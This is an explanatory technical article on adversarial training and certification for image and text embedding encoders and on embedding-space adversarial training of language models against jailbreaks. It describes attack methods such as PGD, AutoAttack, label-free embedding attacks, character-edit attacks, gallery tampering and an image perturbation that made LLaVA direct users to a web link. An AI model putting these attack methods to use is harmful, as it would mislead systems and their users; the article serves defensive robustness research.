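# Adversarial training and certified robustness for embedding spaces: what certificates guarantee and what they leave out

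## What is an embedding, and what counts as an attack on one?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder computes from an input such as an image, a sentence or a voice recording. Developers train encoders to give inputs with similar content similar vectors, which lets software match two faces or find a relevant document by comparing vectors. Image search, recommendation and much of the document lookup behind chatbots work this way.

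Carefully chosen changes to an image can also make a neural network produce a very different output, even when the changes are too small for anyone to notice. In a system built on embeddings, such changes move the embedding, and if it moves far enough in the wrong direction, the system accepts the wrong face or retrieves the wrong document. Most research focuses on two defences. Adversarial training trains the encoder on inputs altered to do the most harm an attack algorithm can find. Certification provides a proof, called a certificate, that no change within stated limits can move the embedding or alter the decision by more than a stated amount. The value of either defence depends on exactly which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

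### Comparing two embeddings

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical current encoder, an open one from Google. The encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers, called a token embedding. A 24-layer network mixes these vectors, and the encoder then averages the results, expands the average to 768 numbers and divides that vector by its length. The result is one vector of length 1 for the whole text, which is the embedding proper. Google's larger Gemini Embedding 2 produces embeddings of 3,072 numbers. It puts text, images, audio and video in the same space, so software can compare a sentence directly with a video clip (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*).

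Two measures of closeness are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose an encoder turns a photo into (4, 3). That vector has length 5, so normalising it gives (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity to a reference vector (1, 0) is 0.8, and to another reference (0, 1) it is 0.6. The Euclidean distances are 0.63 and 0.89. Both measures put the photo nearer to (1, 0), and for vectors of length 1 they always agree, because

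$$\text{distance}^2 = 2 - 2 \times \text{cosine}.$$

When embeddings are normalised to unit length, a bound on cosine similarity converts into a bound on Euclidean distance, and vice versa. This doesn't hold without normalisation. For example, (4, 3) and (8, 6) have cosine similarity 1 but are a distance of 5 apart.

### What systems do with embeddings

The simplest use is classification by nearest prototype. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the embeddings of a few labelled examples of each class and assign a new input to the class with the nearest average. If the prototype for "dog" is (1, 0) and the one for "cat" is (0, 1), the photo above is classified as a dog. CLIP, OpenAI's widely used pair of image and text encoders, can classify images without labelled examples. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space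 Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes how to embed a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and pick the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

Face verification systems decide whether two inputs show the same person by comparing the distance between their embeddings with a threshold. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used embeddings of length 1, for which the squared distance runs from 0 to 4. In one set of photos with varying pose and lighting, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly. By the formula above, that threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.45. An attacker can have two aims against such a system, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call impersonation (being accepted as someone else) and obfuscation (avoiding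 recognition).

Retrieval compares a query with a gallery of stored embeddings and returns the closest ones. Shanbhogue and colleagues, for example, tested their encoder on a gallery of 200,000 images. In retrieval-augmented generation, the returned items are documents, and a language model uses them to write its answer. The retrieval result depends on the query and on every stored item close enough to compete.

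Finally, an embedding can be the input to a larger model. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, process the picture with a CLIP encoder that their developers leave unchanged. The language model then turns the vectors into text through a long computation, so there is no threshold or nearest neighbour to analyse. Reusing the same unchanged encoder also means that many products share its faults.

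### Four points of attack

An attacker may alter the raw input, such as the pixels of an image or the samples of a recording. These values are close to continuous, so the attacker can change thousands of them by tiny amounts.

Words are discrete. No word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad", so an attacker has to swap, insert or delete whole words or characters. The natural measure of such an attack is the number of edits. Each swap replaces one token embedding with another that may be some distance away.

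An attacker who can write to the link between the encoder and the comparison step can also change the embedding vector directly. Researchers perturb vectors during training too, as a substitute for real attacks that takes less compute. Most points near a token embedding don't correspond to any token, so it is hard to say what tolerance to these perturbations proves about text.

An attacker may also leave the query alone and tamper with the gallery, the stored examples that the query is compared with. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) studies a classifier that compares an input with K stored examples per class and discards the M highest and M lowest scores. The size of an attack is the number of stored examples altered. With K = 10 and M = 3, no certificate is possible once the attacker has altered more than six. All of the paper's certificates assume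 that the query is untouched.

A guarantee at one of these points is not a guarantee at another. Proving that no small pixel change to a probe photo can produce a false match does nothing about an attacker who enrols a photo of their own under the victim's name. A language model may tolerate every small shift in its token embeddings and still fail on a synonym, if the synonym's vector lies outside the range of shifts in the proof. (An attacker who can corrupt the training data is another matter again. The CLIP backdoors in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense* come from training, whereas everything above takes the trained encoder as given.)

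There is one standard bridge between the raw input and the vector, the Lipschitz constant. An encoder $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In words, the embedding never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input did. The line between "dog" and "cat" crosses the unit circle at about (0.71, 0.71), so the earlier photo at (0.8, 0.6) has a margin of 0.14, the distance between those two points. If $L$ is 2, no input change smaller than 0.07 can change the photo's label from "dog" to "cat". A useful $L$ is hard to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that bounds on $L$ for a whole network tend to be very loose when the network is expressive, and that computing $L$ around a single input is intractable in general.

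### The perturbation set

Any claim of robustness must specify exactly what the attacker may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts by fixing a set of allowed changes to each input, called the perturbation set, and then considers the worst change in that set. For images, the set is usually a ball, which contains all changes of size at most some ε. Size can mean the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change over all pixels, or the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

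The L2 and L∞ norms permit very different changes. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 1.0 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. Brightening a whole 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level is a change with an L∞ norm of only 1/255 but an L2 norm of about 1.5. Nobody would see the difference, yet an L2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not cover it. Harmless everyday edits can therefore fall outside the set, and they do move embeddings. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine common alterations to images, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found six encoders from OpenAI and Meta generally unstable under them. A glass-like blur alone cut the accuracy of one CLIP-style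 classifier by 9.4%.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and either sends queries to the model or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. Attacks on embeddings often do transfer. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that used several available encoders as substitutes and made closed commercial models describe images as the attacker wished more than 90% of the time. A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every member of the perturbation set, including those that no one would find.

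### Searching the set

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Start at the input, or at a random point near it. Compute the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Take a small step that increases the loss, and if the step leaves the perturbation set, move back to the nearest point inside. Then repeat. For an L∞ ball the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right),$$

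where α is the step size and Π is the move back into the set. An older method takes one large step, which, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts, turned out to understate how vulnerable networks are. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, while granting that isolated worse points might exist.

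PGD can still fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a black-box search that needs no gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, it found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower in 13. Croce and Hein rightly offered it only as a minimum test for new defences. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to assemble combinations of attacks, and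 these beat the strongest evaluation then known for 29 of 45 leading defences.

An attack on an embedding can work without the correct label, which an attack on a classifier normally needs because its loss measures how wrong the answer is. The attacker records the embedding of the clean input and searches for a change that makes the new embedding as dissimilar to it as possible. This search has to start from a random nearby point because cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 at the clean input, so the gradient there is zero. The attacker doesn't need to know how the embedding will be used, and one altered image may disrupt several systems that share the encoder. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tests CLIP with both label-based and label-free attacks.

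The distance an embedding moves doesn't by itself determine whether the decision changes, though. The photo at (0.8, 0.6) could move 0.63 to (1, 0) and still be classified as a dog, while a shift of just over 0.14 in the other direction would change the classification to cat.

### Two measures of accuracy

Given a fixed encoder and perturbation set, a test input is robust if the system answers it correctly and no perturbation in the set changes the answer. For large networks, nobody can compute the exact share of test inputs that are robust, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

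Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still answers correctly under the attacks tried. A successful attack proves that the system is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't rule out others that would succeed. The figure can therefore overestimate true robustness but never underestimate it.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the system answers correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to that radius alters the answer. Most proof methods fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust, so certified accuracy is usually an underestimate. Sampling error can make it too high. Cohen and colleagues' method estimates probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and abstains when the evidence is too weak, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate each time it runs. The method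 reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

Terms vary in the literature. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a proof method verifies. That share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas the term usually refers to an upper bound.

The same bracketing works for embeddings without labels, with "the embedding stayed close" in place of "the answer stayed correct". Xia and colleagues protected CLIP by averaging its embeddings over noisy copies of the image, then measured the share of images whose cosine similarity to the clean embedding stays above 0.5. At an L2 radius of 0.5, they could prove this for 37.2% of images, and their attacks pushed none below the threshold, so the true share lies between 37.2% and 100%. At radius 8, 79.8% of images stayed above the threshold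 under plain PGD, but only 5.4% did under the stronger APGD. An evaluator who used only PGD would have reported a figure almost fifteen times higher than the APGD result, and even 5.4% is only an upper limit on the true share.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but doesn't refute an empirical figure of, say, 90%, which already allows for failures. The empirical figure is also an average, so it doesn't show how easily the weakest inputs can be attacked. To look for weak spots, Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones near a decision boundary, and then tried to push the trained classifier back to the right label. On an adversarially trained network, they succeeded for 91% of the mislabelled images that the network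 had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. Because they picked and mislabelled those images on purpose, the 91% doesn't estimate the success rate on typical images.

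## How does adversarial training make an image or text encoder harder to mislead?

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts an encoder's parameters θ so that some loss is small on the training inputs. Adversarial training first looks for the change δ, within the perturbation set Δ, that makes the loss on each input as large as possible. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at that bad point:

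$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues made this min-max objective central to research on robust classifiers in 2017. Researchers usually apply it to a large encoder by briefly fine-tuning a pretrained model, most often CLIP. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

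### One training step

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, use a fairly simple recipe: 256 images per batch, a budget of 1/255 per pixel value in the L∞ norm, and two steps of PGD. One training step goes like this:

1. Hold the parameters fixed and run the two PGD steps, each of size 1/255, on every image in the batch.
2. Run the altered images through the encoder, compute the loss, and take its gradient with respect to the parameters, treating the altered pixels as constants.
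3. Update the parameters, throw the altered images away and fetch the next batch.

Each training update changes the parameters that the attack targeted, so new altered images have to be generated after every update. This takes a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so two-step training takes roughly three times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten-step training about eleven times as much.

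Treating the pixels as constants in step 2 relies on Danskin's theorem, by which, roughly, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only the worst point it found, which may not be the maximum.

The effect on the embeddings is still large. On 256 ImageNet images, Xing and colleagues found that an attack turned the original CLIP's embeddings by an average of about 34 degrees, compared with under 6 degrees after their full fine-tuning recipe.

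### Attacking the label or attacking the embedding

The loss L decides what the attack looks for, and most of the research concerns this choice. Mao and colleagues introduced the first method for CLIP, TeCoA, in 2023. It uses the text embeddings $t_k$ of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each ImageNet class, and penalises a poor match between the attacked image and the caption of its true class y:

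$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_k)}}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE, which needs no labels and no text. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder and penalise the distance between the attacked image's new embedding and the clean image's old one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2.$$

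In the earlier example, the photo is at (0.8, 0.6), "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" is at (0, 1). If an attack moves the photo to (0.6, 0.8), its label changes to "cat". TeCoA's loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and FARE's from 0 to 0.08. If the photo moves to (1, 0) instead, it matches "dog" exactly. TeCoA's loss falls to 0.31, so an attack that tries to increase that loss would never move the photo there. FARE's loss rises to 0.40, five times its value for the move that changed the label. FARE penalizes movements that are harmless for this pair of classes because some other task might depend on them.

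Schlarmann and colleagues identify two faults in TeCoA. It protects only the embedding's match with ImageNet's class captions, so fine-tuning can badly distort the embedding's relation to all other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) have the same TeCoA loss, though a vision-language model that reads the raw vector gets very different input from each. The FARE loss for that change would be 25, the squared distance between the two vectors.

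They also prove that keeping the new embedding of a clean image close to the old one preserves its match with any text t:

$$|\cos(f_\theta(x),t)-\cos(f_{\text{orig}}(x),t)| \le \frac{2}{\|f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|}\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|.$$

If the old embedding has length 5 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no cosine similarity changes by more than 0.2. This bound compares two embeddings already computed and does not limit how far an attack could move either of them.

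### Triplets, batches and collapse

Both losses have a fixed target. Older encoders for faces and products often learned without one, from comparisons between training examples, an approach called metric learning. Schlarmann and colleagues list work on attacks and defences for such encoders from 2019 onwards. A common loss takes a triplet: an anchor image a, another image p of the same person, and an image n of someone else. It asks that p be closer to a than n is, with m to spare:

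$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|a-p\|^2 - \|a-n\|^2 + m\big),$$

where the letters stand for the embeddings. Here the inner attack has no single natural definition. The attacker could alter the anchor, either of the other two images, or all three at once, and each choice trains a different encoder. Developers also tend to pick the hardest triplets for training, and an attack changes which triplets are hard.

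Collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same point, is the worse problem. Suppose m is 0.2 and a strong attack produces squared distances of 0.9 to the right person and 0.4 to the wrong one, giving a loss of 0.7. A collapsed encoder has a loss of 0.2 whatever the attacker does, so training can drift towards an encoder that is perfectly robust but useless. FARE's frozen embeddings largely prevent this because no single point is near all of them.

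Contrastive losses, which compare each image with all the texts in a batch, cause a milder version of the first difficulty. One image's loss can depend on how the attacker altered the others, so Xing and colleagues optimise all 256 perturbations jointly. Larger batches improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. They suspect that the joint search gets harder as the batch grows, so it finds weaker attacks.

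### Better text for the attack to work against

Most recent methods keep the TeCoA or FARE framework and change the text. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, had a vision-language model write a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet image. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a caption-matching term to FARE's loss. In a preliminary test, clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 to their captions. Attacks on TeCoA's loss lowered it to 0.20, attacks on FARE's to 0.16 and attacks on the combined loss to 0.09. Replacing the captions with class labels lowered robust accuracy by 2.5 points, and shuffling the words of the captions lowered it by 1.8.

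In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to "a photo of a …". Only 64.8% of the attacked pictures also became less similar to richer descriptions written by a language model, so an attack on one phrase partly overfits to that phrase. Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks the average similarity to five descriptions of each class. It discards descriptions that stray from the class name, since language models sometimes invent things.

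Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, also changes the data. It replaces labelled classes with a million image-text pairs from the web and fine-tunes on them with the same contrastive loss that OpenAI used to train CLIP. Two penalties limit how far the model's outputs for attacked images drift from its outputs for clean images and from those of the original CLIP. The penalty on embeddings mostly helps clean accuracy, and the one on match scores mostly helps robustness.

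The accuracies in the table below are averages over image datasets that were not used for fine-tuning. The model classifies these images zero-shot, given only the class names. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are two versions of CLIP's image encoder, and ViT-B/16 splits the image into smaller patches. The TeCoA and FARE rows come from tests by Waseda and colleagues.

| Method | Encoder | Fine-tuning data | L∞ budget | Test sets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
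|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 4/255 | 16 | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, no labels | 4/255 | 16 | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with captions | 4/255 | 16 | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| SAFT | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet with descriptions | 1/255 | 15 | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/32 | 1 million web pairs | 1/255 | 14 | 55.8% | 37.7% |
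| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/16 | 100,000 web pairs | 1/255 | 14 | 56.1% | 33.6% |

Rows with different budgets aren't comparable, and even the last two rows differ in both network and data. With 100,000 pairs, the ViT-B/32 version of AdvFLYP reached only 31.8% under attack, so finer patches help a little, but ten times as much data helps more.

Some of the published leads are also unreliable. On the larger ViT-L/14 network, QT-AFT's average robustness is 24.7%, against 25.5% for FARE. That deficit comes entirely from one two-class set of tissue slides. FARE scores 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which is about what a classifier would get by giving every slide the same answer. Without the slides, QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5%. Zhang and colleagues report a ten-point lead over FARE on ViT-L/14, but on three of the 15 test sets their clean and attacked accuracies agree to the second decimal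 place. That looks like a copying error, so I would put little weight on the size of that lead.

The ranking of methods also depends on who runs the test. TGA-ZSR adds a penalty that keeps the encoder's attention on the parts of the image that match the class text. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a 23.84% gain in robust accuracy over FARE. When Xing and colleagues retrained the method on ImageNet, it scored 37.9% under PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues, who trained on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet, measured 28.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The training data may explain part of the gap between the two AutoAttack scores, but the drop from 37.9% to 0.07% in Xing and colleagues' test suggests that PGD missed attacks that AutoAttack found.

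FARE's score also varies between studies. It roughly ties with TeCoA in Waseda and colleagues' tests but scores 11 points lower under AutoAttack in Xing and colleagues' tests, plausibly because the inner attack took ten steps in the first case and two in the second. At the start of fine-tuning, FARE's attack has zero gradient, as any label-free attack does, so a two-step search has little gradient information to guide it.

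### Training a text encoder

All of these methods leave CLIP's text encoder as it was. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tuned it with a method called LEAF. The loss is FARE's, with sentences in place of images, and the perturbation set contains every sentence within k character edits of the original. (They edit real characters. Perturbing a language model's token embeddings is a different shortcut, with problems of its own.)

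PGD can't search a set of sentences, so LEAF tests random edits instead. It picks 50 random positions in the sentence, tries a space in each and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. Then it tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes about 3 seconds per batch of 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, the stronger attack used for testing. In a short trial, training with the two attacks produced almost equally robust encoders (59.8% and 60.2%).

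The main test used AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, and the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP with a FARE-trained image encoder. Fine-tuning on 80,000 captions raised accuracy under a one-character Charmer attack from 44.5% to 63.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6%.

A single edit can turn "bear" into "beer", and an encoder should not treat the two words alike. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore barred training edits that create new English words. Without that rule, robustness on AG-News rose further, to 66.3%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 65.5%. The embeddings of ten class names had moved closer together, a partial form of the collapse that can occur in triplet training.

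As a side effect, LEAF made captions easier to reconstruct from their embeddings. An optimiser recovered 46% of the words with the robust encoder and 34% with the original. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count this as a gain in interpretability, but it also means that stored embeddings of private text would reveal more if they leaked.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) gives the most useful comparison of how much clean accuracy each method loses, because it trains and tests every method at the same budget. The paper's own method, TRAG, refines FARE, which penalises an embedding's movement equally in all directions. This is wasteful because movement at right angles to every text embedding changes no image-text match. TRAG puts more weight on the directions in which the text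 encoder's output moves when its input varies slightly. The averages below cover 16 datasets, including ImageNet, with ViT-B/32. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 65.6%.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 42.9% / 18.9% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 52.5% / 22.8% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
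| QT-AFT | 61.0% / 39.6% | 56.1% / 29.9% | 52.1% / 23.4% | 48.0% / 18.7% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 56.4% / 28.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

Newer methods lose much less clean accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, TeCoA loses 28 points and TRAG loses 11. But as the budget grows, every method loses more clean accuracy and achieves less robustness.

These averages combine tasks with very different losses. At 2/255, TeCoA's clean accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as "ship" and "horse", falls only from 97% to 90%. On car models it falls from 59% to 25%, and on dishes of food from 84% to 42%. Fine distinctions may suffer more because they depend on small visual details, and adversarial training teaches the encoder to ignore small changes. Part of the loss occurs even without adversarial training. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean ImageNet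 pictures, it lost 1.6 points on other datasets, but fine-tuning on 100,000 clean web pairs caused no loss.

### What carries over to new conditions

Robustness transfers to unseen datasets, but unevenly. AdvFLYP's ViT-B/32 encoder correctly classifies 92% of clean STL-10 images and 79% under AutoAttack at 1/255. On aircraft models, it scores 17% and 6%. Gains on the fine-tuning data are a poor guide to robustness on other data. PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that also penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions, beats AdvFLYP by eight points on attacked ImageNet photos but trails it by 1.5 points on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

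Robustness falls sharply as the attack budget grows. The same AdvFLYP encoder, fine-tuned at 1/255, scores 37.7% under AutoAttack at that budget, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. Altering each pixel value by four grey levels instead of one defeats nearly all of the protection, and few people would notice the difference. LEAF's encoder degrades more gradually. It was fine-tuned on single edits, but it still outperforms the original encoder at up to five edits, the most tested.

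The image results above all concern L∞ attacks and imply little about other norms. A change's L2 norm is never smaller than its L∞ norm, so an encoder that withstood every L∞ change of up to 4/255 would also withstand every L2 change of up to 4/255, or 0.016, but this guarantees nothing about larger L2 changes. The radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified half of ImageNet is more than thirty times that. An L2 attacker can put the whole change into a few pixels, and L∞ training never includes such concentrated changes.

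Downstream models benefit without retraining, which is FARE's main practical attraction. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped robust encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering tests:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean score | Score under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
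| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

With the original encoder, an invisible change to a street photo made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web link. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA still described the street. Scores under attack are still far below those on clean images, so an attacker who only wants to make the answer worse can often do so.

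A robust text encoder also makes image search harder to mislead. When an attacker changed two characters of a search query, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 31% of queries, and the version trained with LEAF did so for 40%. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the image and text encoders separately and did not test an attacker who alters both inputs at once.

### Why a well-trained encoder still has no certificate

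A certificate needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and PGD supplies only a lower one:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{PGD}})\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations its inner search finds. The worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations usually falls too, which is why the method works, but this isn't guaranteed. Certified training instead minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. Even a perfect inner search would establish the worst-case loss only for the training inputs, and a new photo would need its own proof.

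Short text edits are a rare case in which exhaustive search can find the true maximum. A sentence of 100 characters has 201 places for an edit, so with an alphabet of 100 symbols, one edit gives about 20,000 sentences to try. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran this search on 100 AG-News texts. LEAF's quick attack underestimated the true maximum, but the gap narrowed as the attack tried more positions and characters. Such a search could certify one sentence against one edit. Two edits give about 200 million candidates, and for images the search is infeasible. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so if each can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 images to check.

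## Does training against perturbed embeddings protect a language model from real text?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues could train on real text because LEAF changes only a few characters of each sentence. A chatbot attacker can rewrite the whole message or add any amount of text, usually to create a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Searching for jailbreaks during training is slow, so many researchers perturb the model's token embeddings instead. The resulting models resist some text attacks much better, but other attacks still succeed most of the time.

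### Why searching over words is slow

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. An attacker can use gradients to find promising token swaps, but still has to run each candidate through the model to see whether it helps.

R2D2, an early method that trains language models on such searches, requires a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for a single altered prompt, while its own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs 10 of each. On one GPU, a training update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, though R2D2's batch was four times larger.

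The saving over a whole training run is smaller because R2D2 refreshes its attacks only every few updates. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

### Moving the token embeddings

CAT adds a small vector δ to each token's embedding and leaves the tokens themselves unchanged. Given a harmful request x and a harmful answer ŷ, it takes ten PGD steps on δ to make ŷ more likely. Each added vector must stay within a ball of radius ε, which Xhonneux and colleagues set at 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding.

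The model then trains on the perturbed request. The min-max objective now has one term for harmful requests and one for ordinary conversations:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here E(x) is the sequence of token embeddings and f is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first term makes a refusal y more likely and the harmful answer less likely. In these experiments, y is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The second term rewards good answers to ordinary requests. Without it, the model could satisfy the first term by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalises departures from the original model's probabilities.

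Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors that pass between later layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 2. They hypothesise that later layers represent more abstract features, so training there may do more to remove the source of a harmful behaviour.

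They also trained Llama 3 8B with embedding and latent perturbations together. The most successful of their six attacks on the original model worked 48.8% of the time. Refusal training without perturbations lowered that to 13.5%, and adding both kinds lowered it to 6.8%. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. LAT still takes a lot of computation, and He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step inner attack accounts for about two-thirds of it.

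### Isolated points and solid balls

Most vectors near a token embedding match no token. The perturbation ball around that embedding can also miss the words an attacker would use.

Suppose all token embeddings have length 1 and the perturbation ball has radius ε = 0.05. Another token lies inside the ball only if its cosine similarity to the original token is above 0.998. A synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.6 is 0.89 away, almost 18 times the radius. The ball would then contain only one point that real text can reach, the original token. The ball also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it leaves out every attack that adds words.

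Protection against real text therefore requires the model to generalise from unreachable vectors to words. Xhonneux and colleagues give two reasons to think that it does. Fine-tuning the small model Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations did not make it more robust. Across versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the loss under a text attack. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points.

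### A theory from in-context learning

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tries to explain this generalisation using a much simpler model. The model's prompt contains N examples, each a vector x paired with the number w·x, followed by a query vector. The model must infer w from the examples and use it to predict the query's number. Learning from the prompt without changing the parameters is called in-context learning.

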